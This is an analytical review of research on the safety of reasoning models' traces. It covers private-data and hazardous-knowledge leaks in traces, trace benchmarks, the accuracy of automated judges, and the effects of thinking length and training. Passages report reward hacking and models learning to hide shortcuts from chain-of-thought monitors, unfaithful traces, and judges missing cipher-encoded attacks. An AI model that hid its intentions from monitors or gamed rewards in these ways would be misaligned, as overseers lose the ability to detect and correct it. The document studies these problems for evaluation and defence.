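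The case for counting a trace as a leak is clearest for private information, because the harm occurs as soon as the wrong person reads it. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would reveal protected records about other people. In all four model families that could reason, some replies revealed protected information only in the trace, with the share ranging from 3% to 49% of complete replies. Counting traces as well as answers raised Qwen3 8B's leak rate from 42% to 65%. OLMo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked anything in an answer, but half of its replies exposed records in either the trace or the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

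Leaks of this kind are less predictive of what the answer will contain. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) examined 200 cases, half with private data in the trace and half with private data in the answer. The leaks in traces came mostly from mechanical recall, in which the model copied out the data as it worked. The leaks in answers had more varied causes. In 15.6% of them, for example, the model justified sharing one detail by reasoning that it was less sensitive than another. The study concludes that leaks in answers are not simply a later effect of leaks in reasoning, so fixing one may not fix the other.

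A model can also produce harmful knowledge that nobody asked for. *More Sail than Ballast*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this unintended elicitation. In its main example, a user asks about the chemical background of a historical weapon, and the model's trace describes how to make the weapon without recognising the risk. The paper reports that the problem is common across current reasoning models and attributes it to their multi-step reasoning ability.

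A model's answers could pass tests such as StrongREJECT and XSTest while its reasoning traces still contain dangerous material when it answers legitimate questions. To find such cases, testers also have to score the traces it writes for questions about sensitive but harmless topics.

Neither Jiang and colleagues' cross-tabulation nor Zhou and colleagues' comparison measures how much a leaked trace would help someone. A trace may contain guesses, dead ends and errors that the model would have corrected in a finished answer.

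### Measures made for traces

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much of a trace is harmful instead of giving the whole trace a single label. It uses 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of risk. GPT-4o divides each trace into short passages and gives each one of six labels, such as inferring the user's intent, flagging a broken rule, providing harmful content or turning towards a safe alternative. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 89% of the time.

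The benchmark has ten measures, four of which assess the reasoning trace. Risk density is the share of the trace's tokens in harmful passages, and defence density is the share in passages that flag problems or find safe alternatives. Intention awareness records whether the model considers what the user wants before it turns to a safe alternative, and the fourth measure compares that alternative with the original request. The other six measures cover the answer or the whole exchange, including how risky the answer is and how easily someone could carry it out.

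Gao and colleagues tested 19 reasoning models. Five of them show how the measures relate (all on scales from 0 to 100):

| Model | Risk density of trace | Intention awareness | Risk of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 41.3 | 29.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 23.3 | 40.5 | 65.4 |
| R1 | 23.1 | 67.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.6 | 71.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.9 | 87.6 | 4.3 |

Across all 19 models, the risk of the answers had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with risk density and about −0.95 with intention awareness. Models with more harmful traces therefore tended to give more harmful answers, and models that recognised harmful aims more often tended to give safer ones. But these correlations compare models, not individual responses, and there are large exceptions. R1 and the smallest Qwen3 model had almost the same risk density, but the Qwen3 model's answers scored nearly three times as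 high on risk. On cybersecurity and privacy, models often recognised the harmful aim but still gave harmful answers, and these were more usable than those on any other subject.

Risk density is also a poor measure of leakage, because it is a proportion. One hundred harmful tokens make up half of a 200-token trace but only 5% of a 2,000-token trace, and a reader could learn as much from either.

The benchmark's overall safety score has stranger properties. It gives credit for longer and denser responses, and for agreement between the trace and the answer:

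Trajectory coherence = 1 − |r_trace − r_answer|

r_trace and r_answer are the risks of the trace and the answer, scaled between 0 and 1. Under the paper's formulas, an extremely harmful trace followed by an answer of the highest risk scores about 0.82. If the model refuses after the same trace, the score falls to about 0.18. Other components reward the refusal, but this one, which counts towards the model's "safety awareness" score, penalises the model for refusing after a harmful trace. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the total.

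In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) test whether a model that gives a safe answer has understood what was wrong with the request. Their 2,000 test items are of three kinds. Some mix harmful and harmless material, which can lead a model to treat all of it as harmful. Others contain several risks, and a model may notice only the most obvious one. The rest contain a subtle risk that a model may miss. They collect five responses to each item, then calculate Safe@1 for the answers and Think@1, the share of traces that identify the risks correctly.

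R1's answers were safe 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning traces identified the risks correctly only 38.0% of the time (its Think@1 score). That was still the highest Think@1 of the 19 models tested. Qwen3 30B had the safest answers, at 98.3%, but its Think@1 was 30.8%. Zheng and colleagues call this gap between answers and reasoning superficial safety alignment. They suspect that models memorise what harmful requests look like during safety training and refuse them without understanding the risk.

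R1's score of 38.0% doesn't estimate how often it understands an ordinary harmful request. Zheng and colleagues ran candidate items on five reasoning models, including R1, and kept only those on which at least three models showed the fault, which partly explains the low scores. The scores also depend on the mix of items. The published averages imply that items with several risks make up 60% of the test, and R1 scored just 20.8% on those, compared with 67.5% on items with subtle risks. A model that stops after finding one good reason to refuse will fail many of the items with several risks, even though one reason is enough to justify refusing.

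An incomplete explanation could still matter if the model refuses only because of one conspicuous feature, since a user who removed that feature might get help with the rest. The best check would be to remove the obvious risk from a request and ask again. R1's results are somewhat reassuring. It gave five safe answers out of five on 88.9% of the items, so its partial understanding did not often lead to unsafe answers on these particular requests.

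In the same study, fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3 model on STAR-1 raised its safe rate from 41.1% to 80.5%, but its Think@1 rose only from 5.9% to 17.3%. The model had learned to give safe answers to many requests whose risks it still could not describe. Someone who saw only the safe rate might overestimate how well the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

The third benchmark goes down to single sentences. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open-weight models: OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two models distilled from R1. They use 16 labels, each for the part a sentence plays in the reasoning:

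- Ten harmful labels cover setting safety rules aside, finding excuses to comply, working out the harmful task and concealing it.
- Three safety-preserving labels cover acknowledging a risk, checking a rule and proposing a safe alternative.
- Three neutral labels cover considering the user's intent, weighing ethical questions and filler.

The correct label for a sentence can depend on what the model does next. A statement that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it goes on to help. People labelled 691 of the sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using examples they had labelled.

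About 69% of the sentences were harmful, 8.5% were safety-preserving and the rest were neutral. Kakkar and colleagues chose only traces that earlier researchers had labelled harmful or partly harmful, so these shares do not show how often reasoning models think harmfully. The labels are more useful for locating the point where a trace becomes harmful. In about 70% of the traces where the model began the harmful task, the five sentences before that point contained neither a safety-related sentence nor an excuse. A monitor that relies on signs of hesitation or rationalisation would often get no warning.

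Kakkar and colleagues also argue that a safer output can hide more harmful reasoning. They found seven requests for which two models' outputs had different safety labels. In two of the seven, the model with the safer label had a larger share of harmful sentences in its reasoning trace (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). This evidence is weak because there are so few cases and because the "output" labels appear to be the earlier labels of the traces themselves. The paper's total compliance score, 901.5, equals the sum from counting 1 for each of the 785 harmful traces and 0.5 for each of the 233 partly harmful ones. If so, the two cases show only that the label for a whole trace can disagree with a count of its harmful sentences.

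### What happens when training reaches the trace

People who prefer not to train models on their reasoning traces rely mainly on evidence about reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a second model, acting as a monitor, caught reward hacking in coding tasks far more effectively when it read the traces than when it saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the model it checked, as when GPT-4o monitored a more capable reasoning model. OpenAI then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training improved the agents, but with enough of it they learned to keep their intentions out of the trace.

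Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the reasoning trace. If they do, he writes, "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking", and they lose the ability to tell when it misbehaves.

Google has since described a small training run in which a penalty accidentally affected the model's reasoning trace (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). The run was not part of any released model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to hacking fell by 61% over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

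If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was behaving somewhat worse.

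In a comparable run, after Google hid the trace from the process that set the reward, mentions of hacking in the trace stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It does not show that the penalty increased the hacking itself, which might have risen with training anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

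Google's result concerns shortcuts and applies only partly to harmful requests. A model that stops mentioning a shortcut but still takes it has not improved. But when the trace contains dangerous instructions or someone's medical history, removing them stops the leak, even if nothing else about the model changes. Training on the trace can therefore fix a leak while making the trace unreliable as a warning sign.

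Some safety methods with good results train on the trace, including SAVeR², whose reward for harmless content covers the whole response. *More Sail than Ballast* proposes a reward that puts safety first but also covers helpfulness and the faithfulness of the reasoning, and reports better safety with less over-refusal. Models trained in these ways may well leak less, but their clean traces are weaker evidence of harmless intentions than equally clean traces from a model trained without rewards on its reasoning.

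Evaluators cannot always tell which kind of model they have. According to a forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while it trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure may not have changed the traces much, but even Anthropic did not know about it at the time.

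### How faithfully a trace reports what drives the answer

A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations that led to the answer. A model can write an unfaithful trace even if nobody has penalised its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models questions that contained hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%, so a reader of the trace would usually not have learned why the model chose its answer.

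Later work was more encouraging about difficult tasks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study which found that traces are more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to complete the task. A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it can't easily work through a complicated plan that way. This suggests that traces should be better at revealing an elaborate harmful plan than at explaining a quick refusal, for which Zhang and colleagues found that a short check works as well as long reasoning.

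Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist. The same trace score may therefore be more informative about one model than about another.

Faithfulness matters much less when the concern is that a trace leaks dangerous instructions, because a reader can see them whether or not they influenced the answer. For predicting behaviour, harmful reasoning in a trace is more informative than its absence, since a model may act on considerations it never writes down.

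### Traces that users see, summaries and hidden traces

If users can read the trace, it is part of what the model gives them, so a response should count as safe only if both the trace and the answer are safe. By that standard, 58.9% of the R1 family's responses on StrongREJECT were unsafe, compared with 36.5% when only the answers are judged. The same standard applies to any open-weight reasoning model, even if a particular app hides the traces, because anyone who runs the model can read them.

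When a service shows users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, the summary and the answer should be checked for leaks, because those are what users see. The summary may repeat harmful detail from the trace or leave it out, so a good result may reflect the summariser more than the model. The full trace's score is still evidence about the model, but usually only the developer can calculate it.

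If users cannot see a model's reasoning trace, adding its unsafe passages to the attack success rate would count harm that no user received. The developer can still search the trace for misbehaviour that does not appear in the answers, and a harmful trace behind a refusal is a reason to test similar requests more thoroughly. Outsiders cannot check what the developer finds. They also cannot tell whether the model reasons safely or has learned to write safe-looking traces unless the developer discloses whether any part of its training rewarded or penalised the trace.

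## Whether automated judges can score long reasoning correctly

Nearly every safety score for a reasoning model depends on an automated judge, and developers built most of these judges to classify prompts and short answers. If a judge makes more mistakes on reasoning traces than on short answers, part of any measured safety difference between the two may come from the judge rather than the model.

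### Why traces are hard to label

The length of reasoning traces is one difficulty for automated judges. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared unsafe traces with unsafe answers from two older test sets. Nearly all the answers in one set were under 250 tokens, and most in the other were under 500. The traces ran to more than 3,000 tokens, so a judge may have to find a few harmful sentences in a mostly harmless text.

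Traces also change direction. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "however" were much more common in them than in the answers. Li and colleagues found that a safe conclusion often led existing judges to overlook earlier harmful steps.

A judge that reacts only to the subject matter may also make the opposite mistake and penalise a model for assessing a harmful request before refusing it. The HarmThoughts labels showed that some sentences cannot be labelled without reading the text that follows.

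Even experts don't fully agree on which traces are harmful. Three AI safety researchers labelled the 2,200 traces in Li and colleagues' main test set, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They called a trace "harmful" if it gave usable detail, and "potentially harmful" if it hinted at a method without enough detail to carry it out. When the team reduced the labels to safe and unsafe, it counted potentially harmful traces as unsafe, and these make up 334 of the 962 unsafe traces. A judge that called those 334 safe and agreed with the researchers on everything else would have an F1 score of only 79%. A low score can therefore reflect a different threshold for what counts as unsafe rather than a misreading of the traces.

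### Checking judges against people

Jiang and colleagues checked five judges before choosing one for their SafeChain experiments. They gave the 60 StrongREJECT requests to six reasoning models, which produced 360 responses, and labelled each response safe, unsafe or unsure. They dropped the 88 unsure cases and compared the judges' verdicts with the human labels on the remaining 272.

Accuracy alone does not show how a judge will distort a safe rate, because a missed unsafe response raises the rate and a false alarm lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity measure these errors separately. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of unsafe texts that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe texts that it labels safe. Both can be calculated from the accuracy, F1 and correlation that Jiang and colleagues report for each judge. Their figures are consistent with 128 unsafe and 144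 safe responses, assuming that F1 measures the detection of unsafe ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 70.2% | 46% | 92% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 80.5% | 74% | 86% |
| HarmBench's judge | 80.9% | 60% | 99% |
| StrongREJECT's judge | 85.3% | 74% | 95% |
| Llama Guard | 88.2% | 77% | 98% |

Llama Guard, the judge the team chose, missed 29 of the 128 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged only three safe ones. Its safe rates are therefore likely to be too high for models that often respond unsafely. Phrase matching missed more than half of the unsafe responses, probably because long responses often contain a warning or the start of a refusal even when the model goes on to help.

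The pilot was a sensible but small check. Llama Guard's lead over StrongREJECT's judge was eight responses. Leaving out the unsure cases removed nearly a quarter of the sample, presumably the hardest cases. The labels also covered whole responses, so the pilot did not test Llama Guard on traces and answers separately, even though the team used it that way for its cross-tabulation.

### The same judges on answers and traces

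Li and colleagues tested judges on answers and reasoning traces separately. They collected 800 of each from four commercial reasoning models, with about as many safe texts as unsafe ones, and had three experts label them. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for six existing judges on three of the models, with the score for answers first and traces second.

| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
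|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 36.4 / 13.0 | 37.0 / 15.9 | 42.1 / 6.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.9 / 11.3 | 39.0 / 37.3 | 48.5 / 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 / 13.1 | 29.7 / 29.5 | 56.9 / 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 / 23.0 | 34.9 / 18.9 | 44.7 / 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 / 21.4 | 65.3 / 52.7 | 67.3 / 53.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.3 / 3.5 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 57.9 / 52.3 |

Every judge scored lower on traces than on answers for every model, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. The scores on answers are also poor. When half the texts are unsafe, a judge that labels everything unsafe has an F1 of about 67%, by the same arithmetic as for R-Judge. Only one of the 36 scores in the table is higher. The judges with the lowest scores missed most of the unsafe texts.

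Llama Guard had an F1 of 86.1% in Jiang and colleagues' pilot, so the same family of judges can look reliable in one study and nearly useless in another. The two studies used different models and requests. StrongREJECT's requests are plainly harmful, while Li and colleagues drew on four sets, including AIR-Bench, where some requests look innocent. A judge checked on one set of requests may need checking again on another.

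How well a judge scores traces also depends on its instructions. On the traces of open-weight models in the main test set, GPT-4o's F1 was 76.0% with Llama Guard 3's instructions and 87.8% with instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for traces. Gemma 3 27B's F1 fell from 81.6% to 73.7% with the same change. The new instructions use the same safety levels as the human labels, so GPT-4o may have improved partly because it was told what the researchers counted as unsafe.

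Li and colleagues also trained their own judges on 7,000 labelled traces. The larger one, with only 3 billion parameters, reached 91.8% on traces from open-weight models and 81.4% on traces from commercial models, whose traces were not in its training data. Existing judges improved when they read a trace one window at a time, but the best of them reached only 85.3% in that comparison, against 92.5% for the new judge. The length of the traces therefore seems to explain some of the difficulty, and the judges' unfamiliarity with this kind of text seems to explain much of the rest.

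### TRACE

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison in August 2026 with newer judges. Their benchmark has 5,000 items in English or Chinese, each with a prompt, a trace and an answer. Three large models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5) labelled each part safe or unsafe and quoted the words that justified the label. The majority decided the label. If no model in the majority gave an exact quotation, people labelled that part again.

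A vote of three models can produce good labels. When Li and colleagues tried a vote of three other models on their own pilot data, it matched the human label 92.3% of the time. But a judge's score on TRACE still mostly measures its agreement with other models, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain.

Across 18 guardrail models, the average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on reasoning traces, and 14 of the 18 models ranked the three in the same order. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best model on traces, had a smaller gap between answers (86.11%) and traces (84.26%). It missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones.

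Other judges made much more lopsided errors. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mostly raised false alarms, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and several others mostly missed unsafe text. Two research teams using different judges could therefore err in opposite directions on the same responses. All the judges were weak when the attacker had encoded the prompt, for instance with a simple cipher. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on traces fell to 38.9% for such attacks.

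Four of the judges explain their decisions, and Wu and colleagues measured how far the words of each explanation overlapped with the quoted evidence. The best score was under 15%. An explanation that describes the harm correctly in its own words shares few words with a quotation, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the judges were right by luck. People who read the explanations of a different judge, Li and colleagues' larger model, found that it had pointed to real evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky traces.

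TRACE cannot show how often reasoning models behave unsafely. In the benchmark, 46% of traces and 45% of answers are unsafe, but two of the four models that wrote them were versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B with weights edited to stop them refusing requests. Wu and colleagues included these two models to get enough unsafe text to test the judges.

### Finer labels

A developer cannot tell where the reasoning went wrong from a verdict of "unsafe" alone. Kakkar and colleagues tested whether monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, could assign their 16 labels to sentences. They then merged the labels into six groups, then three, then two. They scored the monitors by macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label and so gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

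With two labels, the best type of monitor scored above 0.85 and the other two between 0.70 and 0.80. With all 16, scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.50. Some of this drop was inevitable, because guessing the right label from 16 is much harder than guessing it from two. The best monitors still ranked the right label in their top five about 97% of the time.

Judges that read the text also scored poorly on the 16 labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a macro F1 of 0.56 when given examples, while GPT-4o scored 0.41. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no usable label for 34% of sentences when its instructions included examples. Kakkar and colleagues say that such failures often came from judges refusing to process harmful text. If a study drops these cases, its score will mainly cover the milder material.

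Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the benchmark raised the score to 0.64. Since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly all the labels, the trained model may partly have learned Claude's labelling patterns. The monitors also received each sentence without its context. The people who labelled sentences in context agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80, so judges that read the whole trace might do considerably better.

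### Judges that reason

One possible remedy is to let the judge reason before it decides. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning's Razor* by running the same models as judges with and without reasoning. They took the probability each judge assigned to the label "unsafe" and measured the judge's accuracy at the usual cut-off of 50%. They then raised the cut-off until the judge flagged at most 1% of safe texts, and counted how many unsafe texts it still caught.

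A strict limit on false alarms matters when nearly all responses are safe. If a model gives an unsafe response 1% of the time, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses will produce about five false alarms for every real detection.

| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false alarms, off | Recall at 1% false alarms, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned as a judge | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
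| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| R1-32B | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning raised the fine-tuned judge's accuracy by almost four points, but it made little difference to QwQ and K2-Think and slightly lowered the accuracy of R1-32B. At the strict limit, reasoning greatly reduced the recall of all four judges.

The reason seems to be overconfidence. In one example, a user asked for a video script about making money with AI tools. The judge first put the chance that this was unsafe at 9%. While reasoning, it mentioned that people looking for quick money may fall for scams, and its estimate rose to 99%. When a judge is nearly certain about both its mistakes and its correct decisions, no cut-off can separate them. Telling judges to answer "unsafe" only if they were very sure recovered some of the lost recall. Averaging the scores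 from the two modes also helped, and in a related test on false statements the average did better than either mode alone.

These tests used prompts and ordinary answers, so they do not show how well reasoning judges would score reasoning traces. Reasoning may help a judge more when the text is long and contradicts itself. The result is also less worrying for studies that apply the usual cut-off to sets of harmful requests, where unsafe responses are common. It matters more for the safest current models, whose unsafe rates may be lower than the judge's false-alarm rate.

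### Correcting a score for judge error

The effect of judge error on a score follows from sensitivity and specificity. Let π be the true share of unsafe responses, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the unsafe responses and a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones, so the unsafe rate it reports is:

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and scores the answers of two models with true unsafe rates of 10% and 30%:

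0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.275

The judge overstates the safer model's unsafe rate, at 12.5%, and understates the less safe model's, at 27.5%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15. It would score a model correctly only if the model's true unsafe rate were exactly 20%.

Now suppose that the second model's traces are also unsafe 30% of the time, but that the judge's sensitivity on traces is only 0.60:

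0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.215

The judge labels 27.5% of the answers and 21.5% of the traces unsafe. This makes the traces look six percentage points safer, although the true rates are the same.

Solving the first equation for π gives the correction:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.30 for the answers and (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.30 for the traces. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

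By Llama Guard's labels, R1-8B had an unsafe rate of 52.3% on the 60 StrongREJECT requests and QwQ had a rate of 3.0%. Correcting these rates with the sensitivity and specificity from Jiang and colleagues' pilot, which included both models, gives about 67% and 1%. The correction would strengthen both the team's conclusion that many of the models it tested were unsafe and the contrast between these two.

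The corrected figures are rough. The pilot's estimate of sensitivity comes from 128 unsafe responses and could easily be seven points too high or too low, which would put R1-8B's corrected rate anywhere from about 61% to 74%. QwQ's corrected rate depends heavily on three false alarms. Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 magnifies these errors, more so for weaker judges. The formula can also give a negative rate, as it would for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no unsafe responses on this set.

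The correction also assumes that the judge does better than chance, so that Se + Sp is greater than 1, and that the human labels are right, or at least reflect the standard the researchers want to apply. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses as on the ones people checked. The rates could differ if the judge gets new instructions, if the requests are more heavily disguised, or if one model's unsafe responses are subtler than another's. Using a single pair of error rates for all models, as in the R1-8B and QwQ example, does not account for this last possibility.

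The formula also doesn't correct individual labels, which is a problem for scores that combine several of them. If a model always responds safely, and the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and makes independent errors, the judge will label all five responses to a request safe only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The model's Safe@5 would then be 77% instead of 100%.

To compare traces with answers, researchers therefore need human labels for a sample of each, preferably from every model in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o as the judge when they found that traces were less safe than answers. If GPT-4o misses more harm in traces than in answers, the real gap is wider. If it mistakes a model's discussion of a dangerous request for harmful content, the gap is narrower or may not exist.

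## Whether reasoning itself or the training method lowers safety

A reasoning model could end up less safe than a chat model in two ways. It may reason its way into complying with a harmful request as it works out how to fulfil it. Or learning to reason may have weakened its earlier safety training, so that it would be less safe even if it answered without reasoning first. In the first case, a developer could teach the model to decide whether to help before it starts to reason. In the second, the developer would have to change the reasoning training or repeat the safety training afterwards.

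Researchers isolate the effect of reasoning by keeping a model's weights fixed and testing its safety with the reasoning trace on and off. They also compare the same model before and after it was trained to reason, which isolates the effect of training. Neither comparison is enough alone, because even if a model misbehaves only when it reasons, training taught it to reason that way. The most informative experiments therefore measure the safety of the original chat model, the reasoning model with its trace, and the reasoning model without it.

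### Shorter and longer traces

Jiang and colleagues controlled how long six distilled R1 models could think. In one setting, they opened and closed the trace before the model wrote anything, so it had to answer immediately. In another, they filled the trace with a single sentence saying that the model could answer without much thought. In a third, they made the model think longer by replacing the closing marker with "Wait" whenever the model wrote it, until they had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives safe rates in per cent on the full sets, with StrongREJECT first and WildJailbreak second.

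| Model | Default | Empty trace | One sentence | Extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 / 48.8 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 71.2 / 68.4 | 31.0 / 61.2 |
| R1-7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| R1-8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| R1-14B | 42.8 / 54.8 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 81.2 | 73.2 / 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 50.5 / 57.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 92.4 | 76.4 / 58.8 |
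| R1-70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

On StrongREJECT, all six models were least safe at their default thinking length, and safer with either an empty trace or extra thinking. R1-70B's safe rate, for example, was 99.7% with an empty trace, 55.3% by default and 86.9% with extra thinking. Safety therefore did not fall steadily as thinking got longer.

Jiang and colleagues suggest different reasons why removing the reasoning trace and extending it both improve safety. A model with an empty trace cannot write unsafe reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer, so it defaults to refusing. A model that has to keep thinking can review its reasoning and find the problem. On this account, a trace is most dangerous if it stops after the model has worked out how to comply but before it has reconsidered. Extra thinking raised the StrongREJECT score by 32 points for the largest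 model but by only 6 for R1-7B, which would make sense if the larger model is better at finding its own mistakes. Extra thinking helped much less on WildJailbreak, where five of the six models gained fewer than 7 points. Reviewing the reasoning may be of little use if the model still doesn't recognize a disguised request as harmful.

"Wait" also prompts a model to recheck what it has just written, so this setting changed the content of the traces as well as their length. Traces that grow longer without this prompt might not have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues found that the unsafe responses of R1-7B and R1-8B tended to be longer than the safe ones. But a refusal takes fewer words than detailed help, so this doesn't show that length causes harm.

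Both results are harder to interpret because the judge read the trace and the answer together, so an empty trace left less text to flag. Across the R1 family, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, and these would count as safe without the trace even if the answers stayed the same. But emptying the trace raised the average safe rate of these six models by 57 points, so the answers must have become much safer too. The gain from extra thinking is less certain because judges tend to miss harm in long texts, and some of these traces were very long.

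### The same models before training, with thinking and without

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) collected all three scores for four Qwen and Llama models. The table gives each model's refusal rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o, with StrongREJECT first and WildJailbreak second.

| Reasoning model | Original chat model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
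| OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 / 10.70 | 37.29 / 12.45 | 79.79 / 14.10 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 / 13.30 | 46.04 / 5.80 | 88.54 / 9.40 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.00 / 13.30 | 49.38 / 4.90 | 64.79 / 11.15 |
| R1-70B | 95.63 / 19.50 | 89.17 / 28.25 | 99.17 / 89.10 |

OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B started from the same Qwen chat model, and both learned to reason by imitating written traces. On StrongREJECT, each refused 45 to 49 points less often than that chat model. Turning off thinking recovered 87% of the loss for OpenThinker-32B but only a third of it for s1.1-32B. Both reasoning itself and the training method therefore seem to lower safety, with reasoning accounting for most of the loss in OpenThinker-32B and training for most of it in s1.1-32B.

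These results also help address the doubt about Jiang and colleagues' judge. Zhao and colleagues labelled traces and answers separately for four models on WildJailbreak, and their refusal rates match the totals for safe answers. The gains from turning off thinking on WildJailbreak therefore can't come from removing unsafe text in the trace.

R1-70B's result is harder to explain. With thinking off, it refused 89.10% of the WildJailbreak requests, while the chat model it came from refused only 19.50%, so a return of the chat model's safety training cannot explain the result. The other five distilled models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were also very safe with an empty trace, even though their base models had never gone through a chat model's safety training. They probably learned to refuse from the distillation data. An empty trace may also make a model refuse more requests of every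 kind, or confuse it. R1-70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 71.57% to 41.17% with thinking off. Researchers would need to test harmless requests in the same setting to know how much of the added safety comes from telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to shorten the traces while keeping their substance, by replacing each trace with a GPT-4o summary and having the model answer from that. OpenThinker-32B's refusal rate on StrongREJECT rose from 46.04% to 65.00%, less than half the gain from an empty trace. The rate for s1.1-32B rose by under 5 points, and that of QwQ, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, fell slightly. On WildJailbreak, no model's score changed by more than 4 points. The content of a trace therefore seems to matter more than its length. GPT-4o may also have left harmful material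 out of its summaries, in which case the effect of length alone would be even smaller.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) compared R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B on WildJailbreak with thinking on and off. All three were much safer with thinking off, and the study concludes that safety degrades "only after" thinking is enabled. This does not hold in general, because s1.1-32B stayed 30 points below its chat model even without thinking. Comparing the two modes also cannot show that the three distilled models lost any safety, because they did not come from safety-trained chat models.

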